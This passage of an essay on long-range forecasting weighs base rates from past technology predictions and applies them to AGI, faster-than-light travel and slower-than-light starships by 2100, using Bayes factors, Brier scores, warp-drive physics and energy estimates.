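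Mullins found that success rates did not fall at longer horizons. They were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. She used the same rule as the earlier team, so the rule can't explain why they found 14% for long horizons. The two samples came from different documents, which may matter more than the horizon does. Among the documents from which she checked more than twenty forecasts, the success rate ranged from about one in six for a 1964 report by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation to 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. The RAND report also supplied all but one of the 61 forecasts in her "expert sourcing" category, so we can't tell whether the category's poor result reflects experts in general or only that panel.

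The 30% rule also doesn't test what Alexander asks, which is whether a technology will exist by a given date. If someone in 1970 predicted a technology for 2000, the forecast counts as a success under the rule only if the technology arrived between 1991 and 2009. An arrival in 1985 would therefore count as a failure, although the technology existed by 2000, while an arrival in 2008 would count as a success, although it did not. The RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, which puzzled Mullins's team because the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Open Philanthropy concluded that treating every forecast as a claim about timing led to odd verdicts, and advised against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

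### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy. They collected predictions for 2020 that five authors or groups had published between 1991 and 2000, in sources ranging from a think-tank report to a novel by an army intelligence officer. After dropping vague statements and merging similar ones, they had 81 predictions. Ten senior US Army scientists rated each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

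The pattern by field resembles Albright's. The 38 predictions about gathering, processing and disrupting information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Predictions about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons aimed at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti gave NATO the overall figure as a reason to use such forecasts when planning research.

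The scoring standard was generous. A technology counted as available if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, and judges could award part marks. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasts' caveats, turning "X may be possible if research on Z goes well" into "X will be available by 2020", which is easier to get wrong. And they published two years before the deadline, so a technology that arrived in 2019 counted against the forecaster. The generous standard would have raised the measured accuracy and the other two choices would have lowered it, but it isn't clear which effect was larger.

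Alexander asked whether AGI and starships will exist, not whether they will be widely used, so "available" is still a useful standard for them. A forecast of widespread use would need to start below 76%.

### How forecasters choose what to predict

All these rates describe technologies that somebody thought worth predicting. Kahn and Wiener chose a hundred innovations they considered very likely, so their 45% success rate is for those choices, not for a random sample of everything that people might invent.

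As an invented example, suppose that people in 1967 could have named 1,000 possible technologies, 100 of which arrived by 2000. Two futurists list 100 of the 1,000, and 45 of those arrive. The success rate is 45% on their list, 10% among all the candidates and 6% among the 900 they left out. Being on the list is therefore evidence that a technology will arrive, with a Bayes factor of about 7. A forecaster who gives AI a starting probability of 45% because it resembles the items on such a list has already used the opinion of the people who make lists, so she can't then raise her estimate because experts take AI seriously.

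None of the studies counts technologies that nobody predicted, which is another selection effect. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, because failing to foresee a weapon can hurt a country as badly as predicting one that never arrives. In choosing a default, we therefore know something about how often predicted technologies arrive but very little about how often technologies arrive in general.

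Researchers also discard some forecasts because they can't score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives an example about AI from 1964, which predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine would qualify if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. One of the few old forecasts about something like AGI therefore can't be counted as a clear success or failure.

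Muehlhauser hoped these studies would show how far Open Philanthropy could trust its own long-range forecasts, but he decided that he could learn very little from them. The old forecasters seldom said how confident they were. The studies also offer no convincing measure of difficulty, so a high success rate may only reflect easy predictions, such as a world population above five billion in ten years. Mullins reports that forecasts beat an uninformed guess over every time frame she tested, but Muehlhauser doubts the model of guessing behind that comparison.

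### What a constant 50% costs

We can still work out how the default would have performed. If a share *b* of the answers are yes and a forecaster gives every question the same probability *c*, her average Brier score is

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*c* − *b*)²

The first term is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the true share, *b*. The second is the penalty for giving a different number. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, of which (1/2 − *b*)² is the penalty.

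| Forecasts | Share correct | Score of someone who always gives that share | Penalty for always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti's military predictions | 76% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred | 45% | 0.25 | less than 0.01 |
| Mullins's technology forecasts | 37% | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| The 1964 RAND report | 16% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Fye and colleagues, beyond ten years | 14% | 0.12 | 0.13 |

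The table treats Kott and Perconti's partial-credit scores as a simple share of successes. With that simplification, the 50% default does almost no harm when the true share is between about 35% and 65%, because the penalty stays below 0.03. It does badly when nearly all the outcomes are the same. If one technology in a hundred arrives on time, a 50% forecast adds a penalty of 0.24 to the unavoidable 0.01, while a 1% forecast adds none.

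The comparison is a little unfair to the default, because a forecaster would have to know the true share in advance to give it. Someone who applied the 76% from the military predictions to the RAND report would have scored 0.49, nearly twice as bad as 50-50. A past frequency is a better starting point than one half only if it comes from cases similar enough to the new one.

The same formula applies to online forecasting platforms and tournaments that ask yes-or-no questions about current events. If 40% of a platform's questions resolve yes, a constant forecast of 50% scores only 0.01 worse than a constant 40%. But the share that resolve yes depends on how people write the questions. "Will a starship leave the solar system by 2100?" and "Will 2100 end without any starship having left the solar system?" always have opposite answers. If a platform tossed a coin to choose between the two versions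 of every question, about 50% would resolve yes, however rare the events were. Its users could then forecast 50% every time and look perfectly calibrated, even if they knew nothing about the events.

A better test of a forecaster is whether she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on questions that mostly closed within six months, measured this on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.5. In the figures Open Philanthropy quotes, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. The project's best performers, called "superforecasters", did substantially better, and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

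Ordinary forecasters were therefore no better at telling, a year ahead, which questions would resolve yes than someone who always says 50%. In an earlier project, Tetlock had found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance at around five years, though Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller drop than he had assumed. Alexander's deadline was 79 years away, far beyond the range of any of these studies. The longest horizon in Albright's and Kott and Perconti's work is about three decades. This record gives the default some support, but mainly by weakening confidence in every alternative.

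### Extraordinary claims

Souf would not have accepted 45% or even 14% for AGI, because Souf thought it an extraordinary claim whose probability should start near zero and rise only with extraordinary support. In terms of odds, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary support is a very large Bayes factor. These definitions don't explain what makes the prior low.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, considers forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He concedes that they first struck him as too wild. He thinks this reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it appear very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, we think of the enormous number of start-ups that were not. If someone says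 college will be obsolete in ten years, we remember that it has survived for centuries. Each comparison supplies a starting point and shows what the person making the claim has to explain.

He then looks for the comparison behind the reaction to AI. One candidate starts from the idea that transformative AI would make this the most important century in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky puts his own probability at 15 to 30%. Reaching 15% requires a Bayes factor of about 180 from the higher prior and about 18,000 from the lower one.

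But he thinks this century is unusual even without considering AI. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and computers are less than a century old. If people will found a lasting civilization across the galaxy within the next thousand centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admits that this probability is still too low for his argument by a factor of about a hundred.

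Other comparisons require much less evidence. Davidson's calculation from past effort gave 20% by 2100, and raising that to Karnofsky's figure of about two thirds takes evidence about AI itself with a Bayes factor of about 8. The history of economic growth provides evidence on both sides. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two hundred years, and transformative AI would break that pattern. Over several thousand years, however, growth has accelerated, and one extrapolation of the longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky says the shorter record makes him sceptical of dates before 2036 but not of this century as a whole.

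The most-important-century calculation is about the consequences of AGI, so unlike some other arguments in this family, it doesn't lower the prior for AGI itself. A person could expect machines by 2100 that do most intellectual work as well as people and still doubt that they will determine the fate of the galaxy. A development can also have large consequences without being improbable. Two of the best-rated predictions on the 1967 list were cheap global communication and computers throughout business, which changed ordinary life far more than human hibernation for a few days would have. If Souf meant that AGI would be momentous, that is a reason to examine the claim carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify a probability of a millionth of a percent.

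### Thorstad and Chappell on who has to argue

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Chappell have argued about the burden of proof in a related case, the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will become very low if we get through the next few centuries. Thorstad called the case for it inconclusive. Chappell replied that an inconclusive case may be enough, since even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true would make reducing the risk enormously valuable in expectation.

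Chappell gave the hypothesis a 1% probability without offering new evidence for it. Thorstad objected that anyone who assigns a non-trivial probability to a strong and initially implausible claim must argue for it extensively, and that "manufactured probabilities" are no substitute for that argument.

Chappell answered that his number was only an illustration in an argument about how expected value works. He also disputed where the burden of proof lies, because people disagree about which claims are implausible and he considers some of Thorstad's near-zero probabilities very strong claims. In an example similar to Alexander's starships, Chappell understands Thorstad to assume that people could not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. Chappell says he can't imagine being so sure about the limits of technology even a few centuries ahead. He thinks neither side may treat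 its own prior as the default until the other refutes it.

Thorstad is right that writing down 1% adds no evidence, but neither does writing down 50%. His rule would count against Alexander if AGI by 2100 is implausible to begin with. But we already need a prior to decide whether it is, so we can't use the rule to choose one. Chappell avoids this circularity, but if nobody has the burden of proof, two people with very different priors can both keep them, and evidence as weak as trend lines will not make them agree.

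A parody from the same debate shows why some restriction is necessary. It describes a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to carols. If we give every strange hypothesis 1% to be safe, this one gets 1% too. One participant replied that the carols hypothesis is much more specific than the time of perils, and that people try hard to avoid extinction while almost nobody would work towards compulsory carols. Both points are reasonable, and the second also strengthens the case for expecting AI, which many people are trying to build. But both rely on knowledge of the world, so anyone who uses them is no longer assigning a probability by default.

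### Choosing the reference class

A frequency was supposed to settle such disputes by replacing two people's intuitions with a count. For AGI by 2100, the counts in this section and Davidson's estimate offer these starting points:

| What AGI by 2100 resembles | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Information technologies in Kott and Perconti's set | 87% | 0.15 |
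| Computing and communications on the 1967 list | 80% | 0.25 |
| Anything on the 1967 list | 45% | 1.2 |
| Long research efforts, on Davidson's central estimate | 20% | 4 |
| Forecasts in the 1964 RAND report | 16% | 5 |
| A century's chance of being the most important | 0.1% | 999 |

A Bayes factor below 1 means a forecaster would need evidence against AGI to come down to even odds. The last row applies only to someone who thinks AGI would make the century it arrives in the most important one.

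AGI belongs to all of these classes. It would be a computer technology, an item on futurists' lists, the goal of a long research effort and, if it came, a turning point in history. Probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. The class should resemble AGI in whatever makes a technology arrive on time. Someone who believes that AGI mostly requires more computing power will compare it with cheap communication and start at 80%. Someone who believes that it requires an understanding of the mind that nobody has will compare it with human hibernation, which was also on the 1967 list and also depended on biology that nobody understood. Each chooses the class that fits what they already believe about how AI works, so their frequencies differ because those beliefs do.

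A narrower class doesn't solve the problem, because the class closest to AGI, technologies that equal human thought in general, contains no past cases. If the forecaster widens the class to get more cases, she includes technologies less like AGI and has to judge how different they are.

When a forecaster averages reference classes, the result depends on which classes she includes. Giving equal weight to the 80% class and the 16% class yields 48%, close to the default, but adding the century argument as a third class with equal weight lowers the average to 32%. This is the same partition problem that arises with decades.

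The record gives some support to the contrast between AI and starships. In both Albright's and Kott and Perconti's results, predictions about information came true more often than predictions about physical machines (87% versus 65% in the military set). Albright's explanation matches Alexander's reason for treating AI and starships differently, which is that one field was visibly improving and the other was not. But a forecaster who starts with an 80% probability for AI for that reason has already counted the trend lines that Alexander wanted to consult afterwards.

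## Faster-than-light travel and slower starships

Alexander rejected even odds for faster-than-light travel because it seems physically impossible. That objection rests on the laws of nature, which more research funding would not change. He doubted slower starships because progress is slow and few people work on them, both of which could change before 2100.

### Sending a message into one's own past

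The best-known objection to faster-than-light travel is that an object needs more and more energy as it approaches the speed of light, and would need an infinite amount to reach it. This rules out accelerating a ship past the speed of light, but not every imaginable shortcut. A more general objection applies to any method of sending a message faster than light.

According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which of two events came first, but only if light doesn't have time to get from one event to the other. A faster-than-light message arrives before light could have made the same trip, so for some observers it arrives before anyone sends it.

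This becomes a problem when one of those observers replies. Suppose Earth has a transmitter whose messages travel at four times the speed of light, and a space station is moving away from Earth at 60% of the speed of light.

1. Earth sends a message at time 0. By Earth's clocks, it reaches the station one year later, when the station is four light-years away.
2. Relativity converts Earth's time *t* and distance *x* into the station's time with the formula *t*′ = γ(*t* − *ux*), where *u* is the station's speed as a fraction of the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *u*²). Here γ is 1.25, so the message arrives at 1.25 × (1 − 0.6 × 4), or −1.75 years. By the station's reckoning, it arrived 1.75 years before Earth sent it.
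3. The station has an identical transmitter. The laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves steadily, so its messages travel at four times the speed of light relative to the station. It replies at once.
4. By the station's reckoning, Earth is then 3.2 light-years away and receding at 0.6 of the speed of light. The reply closes the gap at 3.4 light-years a year and arrives after 0.94 years, which is still 0.81 years before Earth sent the original message. Earth's clocks run slow by a factor of 1.25 relative to the station's, so on Earth the difference is 0.65 years.

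Earth therefore receives the answer almost eight months before it asks the question, and could then decide not to ask it.

*Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (Shoshany and Snodgrass, 2023) gives the general condition for a reply to reach Earth before the original message is sent. If the outward and return messages travel at *v* and *w* times the speed of light, both greater than 1, the station must recede faster than (*v* + *w*)/(1 + *vw*) times the speed of light. That is 47% of the speed of light when *v* and *w* are both 4, 80% when they are 2, and 99.5% when they are 1.1. The required speed is always below the speed of light, however slightly the messages exceed it.

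This doesn't prove that faster-than-light travel is impossible. The transmitters might work only at a fixed speed relative to some special state of motion, in which case no reply could arrive early. But under relativity, no state of motion is special, and experiments have supported relativity for more than a century. Or people might be able to send messages into the past, with some unknown law preventing contradictions. Anyone who believes in faster-than-light travel has to accept one of these possibilities, and either would be a bigger discovery than the drive.

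### Alcubierre's warp drive

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows space itself to stretch and shrink, and the speed of light does not limit how fast it does so. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, used this freedom to describe a ship that reaches a distant star sooner than light would through undisturbed space. Space contracts in front of the ship and expands behind it. His formula for the interval between neighbouring events is

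d*s*² = −d*t*² + (d*x* − *vf* d*t*)² + d*y*² + d*z*²

Here *v* is the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and *f* is a function that equals 1 at the ship and falls to 0 outside a bubble around it. Where *f* is 0, this is the formula for ordinary empty space. Inside the bubble, space is also flat but moves at speed *v*. The passengers feel no acceleration and age at the same rate as people at home. They never overtake a light ray beside them, because the bubble carries the light with it.

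If the bubble speeds up at a rate *a* for half of a distance *D* and slows down at the same rate for the other half, the trip takes 2√(*D*/*a*). At roughly the acceleration of gravity on Earth, a trip to a star four light-years away takes four years and reaches a top speed of twice that of light. At a hundred times that acceleration, the trip takes about five months.

The price is negative energy. Alcubierre calculated the energy density that observers drifting through the bubble would measure:

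−(1/8π) × (*v*²ρ²/4*r*²) × (d*f*/d*r*)²

In this formula *r* is the distance from the ship and ρ is the distance from its line of travel. Everything after the minus sign is a square, so the energy density can't be positive anywhere. It is negative in the wall of the bubble, where *f* changes. Ordinary matter has positive energy, and physicists usually assume that no observer measures a negative energy density (the weak energy condition). Alcubierre pointed out that quantum theory permits negative energy in special circumstances, such as the Casimir effect between closely spaced metal plates. But nobody knows how to collect negative energy in large amounts or shape it into a bubble.

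The amounts of negative energy required are enormous, and the estimate for one popular design has recently risen. In 2002 the mathematician José Natário described a warp drive in which space flows around the bubble without expanding or contracting. Physicists had estimated that its negative energy was about *v*²*R*²/Δ, where *R* is the radius of the bubble and Δ is the thickness of its wall. *Zero expansion is not free* (Bolívar, Vasilev and Abellán, 2026) proves that for thin walls the minimum is about *v*²*R*⁴/4Δ³, which exceeds the earlier estimate by a factor that grows with (*R*/Δ)². Space in this design behaves like an incompressible fluid, so whatever the bubble displaces has to flow back through the wall, and most of the energy goes into that return flow.

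One of their examples is a bubble with a radius of 100 and a wall thickness of 10, moving at a tenth of the speed of light. If the lengths are in metres, the negative energy is equivalent to about 0.3 times the mass of the Sun. Without the return flow, it would be about 1.4 times the mass of Jupiter. The first figure depends on which observers measure it and isn't the energy needed to build a drive. Still, it grows with the square of the speed, so a bubble of the same shape at the speed of light would need the equivalent of about 30 Suns.

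The problem of messages into the past also arises in curved space. Alcubierre noted that his spacetime contains no route into the past, but he suspected that a similar spacetime could contain one. Shoshany and Snodgrass constructed such a spacetime using two warp drives. The first drive leaves the traveller at rest on a moving target, and the second brings her home before she left. In earlier designs, a passenger who floated in the bubble always ended the trip at rest relative to her starting point, so she would have needed rockets to land on the target.

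### Recent claims of positive energy

Since 2021 several physicists have described drives that they claim need no negative energy, but most of the claims that still look promising are for drives that travel slower than light.

Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, present a general model of slower-than-light warp drives with positive energy. They conclude that any warp drive is a shell of material coasting at some velocity, so it needs propulsion like any other vehicle. Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, add a warp effect to a shell of ordinary matter and report that the result satisfies all the energy conditions. Their drive moves at a constant speed below that of light, and they do not model how it would accelerate. They list staying below the speed of light among the likely requirements for a physical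 warp drive.

Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) dispute even this modest result. In *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, they argue that the shell is not a solution of Einstein's equations. They calculate that the pressure at its inner surface would have to be negative, whereas Fuchs and colleagues assumed it was positive. They also point out that most of the standard designs need negative energy at every speed, not only above the speed of light. Slowing an Alcubierre bubble reduces the negative energy but doesn't eliminate it.

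The best-known claim about faster-than-light drives came from the physicist Erik Lentz, who proposed a bubble with positive energy made from a plasma. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) calculates the energy directly and finds that parts of it are negative. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) summarizes two general proofs that negative energy is needed. One, by Santiago, Schuster and Visser, covers the broad family to which Alcubierre's drive belongs, and the other, by Olum, covers faster-than-light travel under a particular definition. Both proofs have conditions, and the same paper mentions a faster-than-light drive proposed by Huey that falls outside the first. Its source has no negative energy but consists of thin membranes that extend without limit, which nobody could build in a laboratory.

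Negative energy is one of several difficulties. Barzegar and colleagues list earlier results that a crew couldn't create or control a faster-than-light bubble on demand, and that quantum radiation would build up in its wall and probably destroy it.

### From one half to one in a million

Suppose a forecaster reads all this and puts the probability of faster-than-light travel by 2100 at one in a million. If she started at 50-50, she needed a Bayes factor of about one millionth, meaning evidence a million times more likely if nobody achieves it by then than if somebody does. Six independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were ten times more likely in the first case. But the arguments about infinite energy, messages into the past and negative energy all depend on relativity, so if relativity is wrong in a relevant way, several of them may fail together.

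She can check whether the factor is plausible by imagining that she is wrong. Suppose that physicists discover a new law in 2060 and engineers use it to build a faster-than-light ship in 2095. How likely is it that relativity would still have passed a century of tests by 2021? If she says one in ten, her credence falls only from 50% to 9%. If she says one in a thousand, it falls to 0.1%. To reach one in a million, she must believe that physicists would almost certainly have noticed signs of such a law a few decades before discovering it.

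That is hard to believe, since physicists have missed important things before. Most people who would say one in a million probably started far below 50%. Even before considering any experiment, they would reasonably have thought it unlikely that somebody would overturn a basic theory and use the discovery to build a vehicle within 79 years.

### The chance that the theory is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low probabilities are hard to justify. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any claim that something almost certainly won't happen. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument against it is sound, then

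P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

An expert who calculates that *X* is impossible has shown only that P(*X* | *A*) is zero. The calculation can't show that the second half of the formula is also zero.

In their example, a report gives a catastrophe a one in a billion chance of happening. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Her probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

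A one in a thousand chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish between errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory didn't include heat from radioactivity, which nobody knew about then.

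For faster-than-light travel, errors in the model and the calculation matter less, because physicists have reached the same conclusion in many ways. The early estimate for Natário's drive was wrong for years, but the correction showed that the drive would be harder to build. The main remaining chance of error is one like Kelvin's, in which physicists are missing some physics that nobody suspects. The table shows what different judgments about that chance imply, using illustrative numbers.

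| Chance that the case against faster-than-light travel has a relevant flaw | Chance that someone then builds it by 2100 | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 50% | 1 in 200 |

The last row uses the 50-50 default again. A flaw in relativity wouldn't mean that a faster-than-light drive exists, or that anyone could afford one, so having no idea what is possible if relativity fails doesn't justify a chance of one half. Five years after an American collider began operating, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. They corrected the argument and still put the danger below one in a trillion a year. New physics can also add restrictions, as relativity did when it introduced a speed limit that Newton's mechanics lacked.

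The middle rows seem more reasonable, and they give someone who accepts the physics good reason to put the probability around one in a million rather than one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues' correction matters only for such extreme probabilities. If an argument gives a technology a 10% chance, a small doubt about the argument hardly changes the figure.

### Kinney's comparison with fast minds

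AI may also have limits that nobody knows about. In an online discussion of his work, the philosopher David Kinney said he distrusts the step from imagining something to calling it physically possible. Another participant had suggested that we could scan the brain of a genius such as John von Neumann and run the copy faster. Kinney replied that this might be like getting an object to the speed of light and then speeding it up further, which sounds fine until one learns the physics. The brain might do part of its computing at a level below the neurons, which a scan would miss, or physical limits might prevent the copy from running faster. He added that the idea could also be perfectly coherent, and that we don't know.

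Kinney also argues against assigning probabilities merely because we can divide the possibilities in two. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads will come up either a finite or an infinite number of times. The 50-50 default would give each possibility a probability of one half, but the probability of a finite number is zero. We know this because we understand how coins work. Kinney believes that we have no comparable understanding of AGI and shouldn't claim that its probability is above zero until someone has a well-developed model of how it would come about.

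Human brains are a good answer to the strongest version of this worry. They show that matter can produce human-level intelligence on about twenty watts, whereas nobody has observed a ship or a message going faster than light. Alexander's question was about human-level AI, which doesn't require copies of a brain that run faster than the original. Kinney's doubt is still relevant to superintelligence and to forecasts that rely on simulating a brain neuron by neuron.

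We still can't infer from the existence of brains when people will build something equivalent. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. A forecaster can point to brains to reject physical impossibility as a reason for giving AGI a probability near zero, but she needs other evidence to decide whether its probability by 2100 should be 5% or 50%.

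### What counts as a pretty good starship

In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander asked about "slower-than-light-but-still-pretty-good starships" without saying how good they had to be. NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, have already left the region that the Sun's particles dominate. But at its present speed of about 17 kilometres a second, Voyager 1 would take about 74,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star, so few people would count it as a pretty good starship.

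A reasonable minimum is a tenth of the speed of light, which would bring a craft to the nearest star in about 42 years, within a human lifetime. The deadline also needs a definition, since the craft could be required either to launch or to arrive by the end of 2100. To arrive by then, it would have to launch by about 2058 at a tenth of the speed of light, or by 2079 at a fifth.

The size of the craft matters even more, because kinetic energy is proportional to mass. Each kilogram has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ depends on speed as in the space station example. At a tenth of the speed of light, γ is 1.00504 and each kilogram carries 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. At a fifth of the speed of light, each kilogram carries about four times as much.

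| Craft | Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of motion | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 20% | 1.9 × 10¹² J | Half an hour's output of a large power station (1 gigawatt) |
| 1 kilogram | 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | Five days' output |
| 1 kilogram | 20% | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ J | Three weeks' output |
| 450 tonnes | 12% | 2.9 × 10²⁰ J | Half of the world's yearly energy use |
| 10,000 tonnes | 10% | 4.5 × 10²¹ J | Seven years of the world's energy use |

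These figures are minimums because they leave out the energy needed to accelerate the fuel, the energy the engine wastes, and any energy for stopping at the destination.

Each kilogram of Voyager 1 has about 140 million joules of kinetic energy, and reaching a tenth of the speed of light would take three million times as much. NASA's Parker Solar Probe set the spacecraft speed record of about 192 kilometres a second in December 2024, but that is only 0.06% of the speed of light, and the probe reached it by falling towards the Sun. Starships need speed to leave the solar system, and no probe launched since 1977 is leaving it faster than Voyager 1. Alexander's remark that space travel "isn't advancing that fast" therefore understated the case, since there has been almost no progress by this measure in half a century.

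### Daedalus, Starshot and Millis's estimates

Engineers have nevertheless designed starships. Between 1973 and 1978, volunteers from the British Interplanetary Society designed Project Daedalus, an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, after some fifty years. It would reach 12% of the speed of light by fusing small pellets of deuterium and helium-3. The ship would have a mass of 54,000 tonnes at launch, including 50,000 tonnes of fuel and about 450 tonnes of scientific payload. Fusing a kilogram of that fuel releases about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, which is less than a kilogram of ship needs to reach a tenth of the speed of light, so most of the ship's mass had to be fuel. Helium-3 is so rare on Earth that the designers planned to extract it from Jupiter's atmosphere.

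Breakthrough Starshot avoided the fuel problem by designing a craft with no engine, which lasers on the ground would push. The investor Yuri Milner announced the project in 2016 with $100 million for research. The lasers, with a combined power of around 100 gigawatts, would accelerate sails weighing a few grams to a fifth of the speed of light within minutes, and the sails would pass Alpha Centauri about twenty years after launch. At that speed, one gram has the kinetic energy of less than $100,000 of electricity at ordinary prices. The hard parts are building the lasers, keeping the sail intact and sending a signal home from such a light device. By 2025 the project was reportedly on hold, after spending only a small part of the money. When Alexander wrote in 2021 that hardly anyone was working hard on starships, Starshot was the main exception.

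Marc Millis, who had led a NASA project on advanced propulsion, estimated in 2010 that the earliest interstellar missions were probably about two centuries away. He extrapolated how much energy people would produce and what share of it would go to spaceflight, then compared the result with the energy the missions would need. One of his cases was a probe that would take 75 years to reach Alpha Centauri, averaging less than a tenth of the speed of light.

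A forecast centred on 2200 can still leave a meaningful chance of a launch by 2100. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, as for AGI, that chance is 12% with a spread of a factor of 2 and 28% with a factor of 4. But a probe of a few grams needs so little energy that Millis's method is little help in predicting when one will launch, and someone who counts such probes as starships should expect an earlier date.

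### Little effort now and little effort for 79 years

Alexander infers a low probability from the low level of effort, which assumes that effort will stay low or rise too late. A technology that nobody works on won't arrive, but 79 years is long enough for people to start working on it. In 1890 nobody was working seriously on a flight to the Moon, and 79 years later two astronauts walked on it. This example was picked with hindsight because it succeeded, so it shows only that a neglected technology can still arrive within that time.

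The history of starship projects is less encouraging, because people start them fairly often but stop long before they build anything. Project Orion lasted from 1958 to 1965, Daedalus for about five years in the 1970s, and Starshot for less than a decade.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that some government or company begins a serious programme and keeps paying for it, and that such programmes take 40 years and half of them succeed. Only programmes that begin within the first 39 years can finish by 2100. The chance that at least one begins in that period is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or 32%, so the chance of a starship by 2100 is about 16%. If the yearly chance is 0.2% instead, the chance of a starship falls to about 4%.

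Starting from even odds, these results correspond to Bayes factors of about 1/5 and 1/26. Low effort is therefore evidence against starships, but much weaker than the evidence against faster-than-light travel. To justify a probability as low as one in a thousand, someone has to argue that people will remain uninterested for most of the century or that they will fail to solve the engineering problems even if they become interested.

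She should also be careful about counting the two considerations separately. Few people work on starships, partly because engineers can see how much energy they need and partly because nobody expects to make money from a probe whose first pictures arrive decades after launch. The lack of profit is little evidence about whether a determined effort would succeed. AI is different because a slightly better system is useful immediately, and its revenue pays for the next one.

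### How starships depend on AI

The probability of starships also depends on whether AGI is developed. Machines that do most intellectual work as well as people could design engines, run factories and greatly expand the energy supply. They could also crew the ships, which would then need no food, air or return trip. Millis's extrapolation assumes that the economy keeps growing roughly as it has in the past, and AGI is one of the few developments that could make that assumption badly wrong.

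Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI by 2100 has a probability of 0.5, and that starships have a probability of 0.4 if AI arrives and 0.02 if it doesn't. Then the probability of starships is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21

Nearly all of the 0.21 probability of starships comes from futures with AI. The probability of both is 0.20, while that of starships without AI is 0.01. If the two were independent and had the same overall probabilities, the probability of both would be about 0.105. If starships exist in 2100, the probability that AI does too is about 95%.

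A forecaster with these beliefs who changes her probability for AI must also change her probability for starships. If she raises the first to 0.8, the second rises to 0.32. If she lowers the first to 0.2, the second falls to about 0.10. Evidence about computers therefore changes her estimate for spacecraft, even though nobody has tested a new engine.

When AI arrives also matters, because even very capable machines need time to build things. The 0.4 could be a weighted average of two cases. If AI arrives by 2060, with probability 0.3, starships might have a 60% chance, and if it arrives between 2061 and 2100, with probability 0.2, they might have a 10% chance. Together, these cases give the same 0.20 probability of getting both technologies. A forecaster who expects AGI only in the 2090s should give it much less weight in her estimate for starships.

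Alexander put AI at 50% or more. If he also put starships at 10%, he could consistently give them at most a 20% chance in a future with AI, even if he thought they had no chance without it. That may be right, since AI could arrive too late, cause a disaster, or find better uses for the energy. But he would need to argue for one of those reasons, because the lack of people working on starships in 2021 is weak evidence about a world where machines can do the work.

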